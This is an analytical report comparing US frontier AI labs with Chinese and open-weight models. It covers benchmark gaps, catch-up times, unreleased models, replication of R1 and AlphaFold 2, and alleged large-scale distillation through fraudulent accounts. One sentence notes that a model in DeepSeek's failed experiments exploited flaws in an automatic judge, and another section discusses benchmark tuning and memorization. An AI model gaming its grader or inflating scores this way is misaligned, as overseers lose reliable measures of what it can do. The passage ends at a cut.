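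These figures are lower than the seven months for China partly because American companies such as Meta also released strong open-weight models, especially before mid-2024. The 2026 figure also depends on a lenient test. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated the index many times with resampled scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the runs. If Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the gap would have been six months. Six months is probably the better estimate, because the average gap in scores was eight points, which is nearly seven months of frontier progress at 14 points a year.

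A separate comparison from 2026 used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, without combining their scores. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every five percentage points, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed a threshold to when the first open model did. The most recent gap was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and it has grown since.

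This method also has weaknesses, several of which exaggerate the gap. Testers often run more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky high score. For private tests, they also often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy scores lower than it should. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the decisions about which of the roughly 110 data points to accept, though the people in charge overruled some of them. Even so, the difference between public and private tests is large enough to take seriously.

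Two government bodies have tested the Chinese models themselves. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released this open-weight model on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. In cybersecurity it was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2.

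The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a lead of four months on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and it warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match the jump that closed models made in April 2026.

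### Is the catch-up time halving?

The most striking claim that leads are getting shorter comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, because one era's tests are too easy for the next era's models. They ran most of the tests themselves, averaged the results, and then asked how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each era.

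| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

They conclude that the time halves in each era. They describe a repeating cycle in which the gap opens when a frontier lab finds a new method and closes as others work out what it did.

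There are only three data points, and the last one depends on which model the lead is measured from. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because experts generally regard it as the first reliable *agent*, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. But GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the start of the agentic era, did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models needed six months to match it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lead fell from 8.5 months to six, which is much less than a halving.

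An open model can also match the first model of an era and still trail the current leader. In the agentic era, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era and every 120 in the second. At the current rate, the two companies would have released about three more models in the 4.8 months that open models needed to match Opus 4.5. So the catch-up time can fall while the gap to the newest model stays the same or grows, which may be why the results from SemiAnalysis and from the 17 benchmarks seem to conflict.

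### The second half of 2026

Kimi K3 revived the argument in July by coming close to the American frontier. It ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems, where Kimi K3 is strongest, make up more than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index.

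After the summer, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index seemed to widen. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August Kimi K3 and Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 both had 60 points and Claude Opus 5 had 63. On November 27, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, which accounts for part of the increase from 3 points to 18.

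Tom's Hardware also reported that the gap could grow to nine months, from the three to six months that Mozilla had estimated for open-weight models in September. Nobody has yet measured a nine-month gap, and the projection depends on whether American restrictions on chips and distillation slow the Chinese labs. The article cites a more direct estimate from Epoch AI of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests that the gap has widened since, though the evidence for widening in late 2026 is still tentative.

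Other analysts have reported that the gap has almost disappeared. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October, down from 9 percent in May. The October figure compares a DeepSeek score of 81.1 with an Anthropic score of 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark.

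A gap between two models' test scores can't be read as a length of time, because its size depends on the test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 92.9 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, which had become too easy to show the difference between them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent.

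### Leads among the American labs

A success story in which one careful project gets ahead requires that project to be ahead of its nearest rival, not only ahead of China. For each of the top American labs, the nearest rival has usually been another American lab. Epoch AI's scores for these labs' main releases over five months show how often the leading lab changed.

| Release date | Model | Developer | ECI |
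|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| November 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 149.9 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
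| April 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

The top score went from Google to OpenAI, back to Google and back to OpenAI in less than four months. Even this order is uncertain, because most of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and Epoch revises the scores as it adds results. Claude Opus 4.5 has the longest gap in the table, with almost exactly the score that GPT-5 had achieved three and a half months earlier. Yet SemiAnalysis credits Opus 4.5 with starting the agentic era, so a lab can be behind on a general index while leading in the ability that customers turn out to want most.

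The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for public release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. If any recent model gave one lab a large lead, it was probably this one, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just 16 days later.

*How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis, was the first careful comparison of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it found little difference between them. It used public test results to estimate how far each model was ahead of the earlier trend. Mythos Preview was one to two months ahead in general ability. Its largest lead on a high-quality test was about three months, on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, though it may have memorized some of the answers. In cybersecurity, the pooled estimates were effectively tied,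 at about three weeks ahead of trend for Mythos Preview and six weeks for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's own chart placed Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of trend. But Anthropic drew that trend using only its own models, so the chart can't show whether the gap reflects a jump in the frontier or Anthropic catching up with OpenAI and Google.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reached a different result for cybersecurity. It combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

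Epoch could explain most of the disagreement. Some earlier tests had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that partners received in April. Several older benchmarks were also so nearly solved that they could not show a large difference. By June, harder benchmarks had appeared, and AISI had tested the April version. That version completed a network simulation called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it at all.

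CAISI's results for the two models, in percent, suggest that the lead was real but narrow.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 92.9 | 95.5 |

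Mythos Preview was far better at building attacks, while the other differences were small and did not all favor it. Even within cybersecurity, Epoch was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws. Partners reported many more flaws after getting access, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. In the code library curl, which its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

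Because GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, Epoch's central estimates imply that Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI in cybersecurity was about four months rather than seven. On general ability, Mythos Preview scored 161 points, against 158.2 for GPT-5.5 and 159.4 for its Pro version, which implies a lead of six to ten weeks at the usual pace of progress. The uncertainty is wide enough that this lead could have been zero.

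In late June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized version of its model. It scored 85.6 percent on the CyberGym benchmark, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. This shows how quickly a rival could match the benchmark score, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had caught up at building attacks, because Epoch regards CyberGym as essentially solved.

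### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. CAISI's programming tests suggest this effect can be large. GLM-5.2 was less than six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has kept private. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, but the same pattern appeared in the 17-benchmark comparison.

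American labs also tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes subtle tuning as standard across the industry and says many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had found that at least 16 percent of the problems were faulty. A model should therefore not score much above 84 percent without luck or memorized answers. Anthropic denied that memorization was the main reason for the model's improvement. Tuning hides part of a gap only if the follower does more of it than the leader, and the private tests suggest that Chinese labs do more.

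The measured lead also depends on which tests a developer chooses. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, but the list included no serious mathematics. When Epoch tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Scores also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. As scaling01 points out, this would matter a great deal in a conflict, and American companies have more and better chips. But some of the Chinese models are much cheaper to use. One of AISI's network simulations cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. No index measures how much work all the copies of a model could do together, which a decisive advantage would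 depend on.

### Models held back before release

Most of these comparisons use release dates, but a company has a new model for some time before releasing it. The real gap is the measured gap plus the leader's release delay minus the follower's. If the two delays are equal, the measured gap is accurate.

Some of the delays between training a model and releasing it have been long. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says that OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Redwood thought that competition had since made companies release models soon after training and testing them.

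Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Anthropic's staff had some version of it by February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Cloutier and colleagues assume that its training ended in mid-February, about 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a related model for general use, in June. If a Chinese lab releases its models one month after training them and an American lab waits 114 days, a five-month gap between releases would mean a gap of nearly eight months between the ends of training.

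scaling01's estimate is lower, namely that more thorough safety testing at American labs could add about a month. Chinese labs sometimes wait too. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. And since GPT-4's delay was longer than that of Mythos Preview, Cloutier and colleagues argue that safety testing can't explain why open models seem to be catching up faster than they used to.

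The American labs have been holding back more since the summer of 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September the company planned a broad release but would at first reserve the strongest of these abilities for trusted testers. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that it had paused some of its training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

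Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic did not intend to release but that its staff used heavily for programming and for generating data. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Measuring leads by comparing release dates leaves out models like this one, which have no planned release.

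The capability gap between internal and public models seems to have grown by late November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's summary of it, *'Stop training new models'*, says both companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

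None of these reports converts the difference into months, and outsiders don't have the scores to calculate it. The difference probably makes the lead over the Chinese labs longer than the public figures suggest, unless those labs also have equally strong unreleased models. It is much weaker evidence that one American lab is ahead of the other, since both have such models.

Delayed release also makes it harder for a lab to know whether it is ahead. A lab can test its internal model only against its rival's public one. If two labs are level and each releases its models three months after building them, both will see themselves as three months ahead.

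## How do followers rebuild what the leader has built?

A follower can rebuild a leader's advance without getting hold of the leader's model. Once it sees that something works, it can move people and chips to the same problem. Whatever the leader has published narrows the search, and the follower then runs its own experiments and training. Followers came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months, and to DeepMind's protein-folding system in about seven. Those times are similar to the four-to-ten-month gaps between the best American and Chinese models.

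Much of what followers save comes from knowing what to work on. One unnamed source told AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI, that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT in 2022. According to the source, DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. A lab that is short of chips has a clear incentive to let others risk theirs on untried ideas and to commit its own once an idea has worked.

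### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. It was the first *reasoning model*, a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 9 percent.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave rivals an outline of the method. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. But OpenAI did not publish its training data, algorithm or way of scoring answers. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Rumors added a little detail, but outsiders did not clearly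 understand how the method worked, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*.

DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later, on November 20. DeepSeek (2024) said it matched o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released, on two mathematics benchmarks. A forum post from that day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, rated it weaker on other tasks. The person who posted it had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement, with open weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

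*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several failed attempts. The researchers tried rewarding the model for each correct step rather than only for a correct answer, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was right, and the model could exploit flaws in an automatic judge. They also tried tree search, a method used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search could get stuck. Early experiments with small models failed too, because the models wrote longer answers without reasoning any better.

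The method that worked was simpler. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them, mainly by checking the final result. Training then made each answer more or less likely roughly in proportion to (r − m) / s, where r is the answer's score and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 scores, so an answer became more likely only if it scored above the average for that question. This raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's large base model from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The trained model's output mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read, so the team added further rounds of training.

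The final version matched o1 on competition problems but not on everything. These are some of the scores, in percent, that Guo and colleagues report for it and the December 2024 version of o1.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical programming) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
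| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

On SemiAnalysis's tests, no open model matched even o1-preview until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025.

The final training took just under 12 days of the four months, running on 512 chips for about 198 hours and then another 80. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, which includes some data preparation but not the failed experiments or the base model.

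DeepSeek also had a head start. Its researchers had published the scoring method earlier in 2024, and the company had a strong base model in development. The paper mentions a further experiment on a model from August 2024 but does not make clear whether the team ran it before o1 came out. If they did, DeepSeek was already partway to a reasoning model by then, and four months understates how long replication takes.

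The base model was also trained on web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. But in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the machine learning researcher Lewis Tunstall said the method probably doesn't need OpenAI's outputs, citing replications by other labs.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind presented it in late 2020 at CASP14, a competition for such systems. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how a small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months.

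The academics knew AlphaFold 2's general design. It took in a protein's sequence lined up with those of related proteins. It used attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of their input to one another, and produced the protein's shape directly, by a method that didn't depend on the protein's orientation. The academics didn't know the detailed architecture, the formulas that measured the network's errors during training, or DeepMind's other training methods, so they had to find their own.

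Training their system, RoseTTAFold, took four weeks on 64 chips, so the other six months or so went mostly on design, experiments and writing up. By Ho's reading of a chart, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 out of 100 for the accuracy of its predicted shapes and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. Ho roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on July 15, 2021, the same day the academics published theirs. After that, anyone could copy the details, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to close the remaining gap by themselves.

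### The floor on catching up

Ho argues that a follower can catch up only so fast by copying. Even if it understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release, it would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. At the frontier's recent pace, three months of progress is about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Followers also pay for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6 percent of it on the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating data, training unreleased models and other research. If followers could skip most of the exploration, final training should take up a much larger share of their budgets.

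Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training accounted for 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. For every dollar of final training, MiniMax therefore spent about $3.40 on other research compute and Z.ai about $7.10, compared with about $9.40 at OpenAI. But MiniMax's final training share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion.

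The totals behind these shares also differ greatly. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's total, and still produced models only some months behind the frontier. This suggests that followers need experiments, but far fewer than leaders do. Training on the leaders' outputs may account for some of the saving.

Training can take less than the three months that Ho allows for it. R1's final training took 12 days because DeepSeek was adding reasoning to a base model it already had. Ho has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The minimum time is much longer when an advance requires a new and larger base model than when a lab can add it to an existing one.

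Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that reasoning was easy to copy because it was new. Every lab was spending so little on training models to reason that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. BGR quotes his prediction that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as labs spent more. Nearly two years later, several Chinese companies still produce reasoning models within months of the frontier, so the change has come more slowly than he expected.

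### Can copying make up for a tenfold shortage of compute?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Copying can make up for such a shortage only if it helps followers much more than leaders, and Ho doubts that it does, because ideas spread in both directions. DeepSeek published its recipe for R1, including what failed, and any American lab could use it. Leading labs also follow the academic literature and hire researchers from smaller rivals. If both sides adopt the same trick, a tenfold gap in compute remains. Some methods favor the leader because they save more compute in larger training runs.

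Ho also cites an economic study of these spillovers, in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 percent. Market value is a poor measure of AI capability, as Ho acknowledges, but the effect looks too small to replace nine-tenths of a compute budget.

The measured gaps seem too small for a handicap like this. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, found that open models were staying about six months behind. Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, had expected them to fall further behind because the top American labs can spend much more.

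A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute may be less than a year behind. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful each year. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would be log 10 / log 12 years behind, or about 11 months. If the follower is only six months behind, it is short of effective compute by a factor of about 3.5, so it has made up a factor of nearly three. These growth rates are only illustrative, but the result fits Ho's view that followers can narrow a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Ho attributes most of that narrowing to training on the leaders' outputs and only a little to copying their ideas.

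Comparing individual companies may also exaggerate the handicap. Lambert points out that Chinese labs deliberately share ideas and build on one another's work, so each runs only some of the experiments it benefits from. American labs can read the same papers, but they already have the compute to run many of those experiments themselves.

Replication can't explain the much smaller gaps between American labs. GPT-5.5 followed Claude Mythos Preview too quickly for OpenAI to have developed it in response to Anthropic's model. The two companies were doing similar work at the same time with large budgets, and a lab with a competitor like that can lose its lead even if nobody copies it.

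### Meta falls back

A follower can also fall further behind, even with plenty of money and chips. Meta's Llama models used to be the open models that people compared with the frontier. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek published the recipe for R1. Lambert observed that, by February 2026, all the open models that had prompted talk of catching up over the previous year were Chinese.

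Ho mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth, an open-weight Llama 4 model, in favor of a closed one. Meta also went on a hiring spree for a new AI division. Some of its decline among open models may therefore come from a move towards closed ones. But Meta lost its lead among open models even though it could read DeepSeek's paper like everyone else. Compute doesn't guarantee success either. Ho thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, were probably inefficient for their size.

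### How long an advance stays exclusive

Replication limits how long a lab can keep an advance to itself, but rivals can only start copying once they know the advance exists. OpenAI reportedly kept o1 secret for ten months before announcing it, and DeepSeek's preview followed ten weeks after the announcement, so OpenAI's total head start was about a year. A lab can extend its head start by keeping its best models internal, unless information leaks or a rival independently has the same idea.

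The follower can rebuild every advance and still never catch up. Suppose the leader reveals a new advance every two months, and the follower takes six months to rebuild each one. The follower will always be three advances behind. If the leader stops, the follower will have all three within six months. It will then have nothing left to copy and will have to do its own exploration, probably with less compute than the leader.

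It is less certain that a follower could then overtake the leader. AI Under Heaven recounts a story from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, in which a Soviet official told engineers to copy an American microchip without changes. Miller argues that this policy condemned the Soviet Union to permanent second place. Liang warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it did not become more original. But DeepSeek has developed efficient methods of its own, and a lab that has nearly caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead than one that is far behind.

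Besides replicating what the leader has shown them, rivals can train on the outputs of its models, hire its staff or steal its weights. If replication were the only threat, a leader that paused for safety work could expect to stay ahead for a few months, and its rivals would probably slow down once they had rebuilt everything it had shown them.

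## How much does training on the leader's outputs shorten its lead?

Training on the outputs of American models probably saves the leading Chinese labs between two and seven months, though nobody has measured the effect directly. The best-known estimate, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is that it saves them about 6.5 months and that the United States would otherwise lead by about 13. Some researchers who build models think this copying matters much less than such figures suggest. A follower can train only on the outputs of models it can access, so the saving also depends on what the leader releases.

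### From a query to a trained model

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many tasks, such as programming problems, and saves the answers, along with the reasoning when available. It removes duplicates and mistakes, then trains its own model to produce similar text when given similar tasks. Developers call this last step supervised fine-tuning.

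In the original version of distillation, from 2015, the student model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't expose these probabilities, as Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so a rival can train only on the text.

The leader's text is valuable because it results from expensive trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a hard problem many times before it succeeds, and every failed attempt uses compute. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that obtains the successful solution can train on it without repeating the failed attempts.

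*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes how developers also use a stronger model to invent practice tasks, clean training data and grade a weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning. Grading is most useful for long tasks, because their results are harder to check. A sum is easy to check, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still works after conversion to another language.

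DeepSeek tested how well R1's skills would transfer by fine-tuning several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It did no reinforcement learning on these student models. The table gives scores in percent for R1 and four students from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Weights, in billions | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
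|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 16.9 | 33.8 |
| Second student | 7 | 55.5 | 37.6 | 49.1 |
| Third student | 14 | 69.7 | 53.1 | 59.1 |
| Largest student | 32 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 71.5 |

The largest student had about a twentieth as many weights as R1 and scored about 90 percent as high in mathematics. The smallest scored little more than a third as high, and on the science questions it was only somewhat above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The team also applied reinforcement learning directly to a model with 32 billion weights. This took much more compute than distillation, but the model scored 47 percent on AIME, far below the distilled model of the same size.

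These results probably exaggerate what distillation can do for a lab near the frontier. DeepSeek owned the teacher and had access to its full reasoning, and the student models had a lot of room to improve. Hindustan Times cites a later study in which one of DeepSeek's small student models went from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test. A large model that is only months behind has less room to improve, and its developer often can't see the teacher's reasoning.

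### What the American companies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company published much larger figures in a second report in September. Those figures, given below, come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

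| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

The September figures in the table add up to about 190 million. Hindustan Times reports a total of more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, which is still over eleven times the February figure.

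In the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, the companies mostly collected examples of Claude writing software, using tools and reasoning through problems. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. According to the September report, Alibaba collected the reasoning of two Claude Opus models to train three generations of its Qwen models. It also used Claude as a research assistant to develop its training infrastructure and work on model design. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot's customers saw the answers without knowing they came from Claude.

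Other American companies have made similar complaints. According to CNAS, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning to train R1, and has since described a "maturing ecosystem" of Chinese distillation. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not say who was behind it. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that all three companies considered the practice a breach of their terms of service, and therefore a breach of contract.

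On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint alert naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had systematically mined American models, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

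The accusers have a stake in this. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls on chips. It argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't mean the controls are failing, because much of that progress comes from American models. It also wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. The American government has an interest in defending its own restrictions.

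Anthropic can count exchanges on its own service, so its totals are probably about right for the accounts it identified. Outsiders can't check how it linked those accounts to particular companies, and Anthropic can't see everything the companies did with the answers. Some of the forwarded requests may have served mainly to give customers a better reply. There is some outside evidence, since Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. But the web is full of text by American models, so a lab can pick up some of this resemblance without querying them.

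### The Chinese replies

China's government has rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026) report in the state-owned Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that one Chinese expert, Tian Feng, called distillation a common technique across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic accused in September. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times's request for comment.

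Tian is right that distillation is common, and the dispute is about permission and scale. American labs distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and American and Chinese companies train on each other's outputs. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated some of its early training data with models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 partly on data illicitly obtained from American labs. The White House science adviser named Claude Fable 5 as the source but offered no public proof. According to the blogger ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, too little time to train such a model. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

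The 37 days make it unlikely that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mainly from Fable 5's outputs. Moonshot could still have used them in a final round of fine-tuning, since the last phase of R1's training took only about 80 hours. It could also have trained on the outputs of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic had already accused it in February of distilling those models.

### Where the 13 months come from

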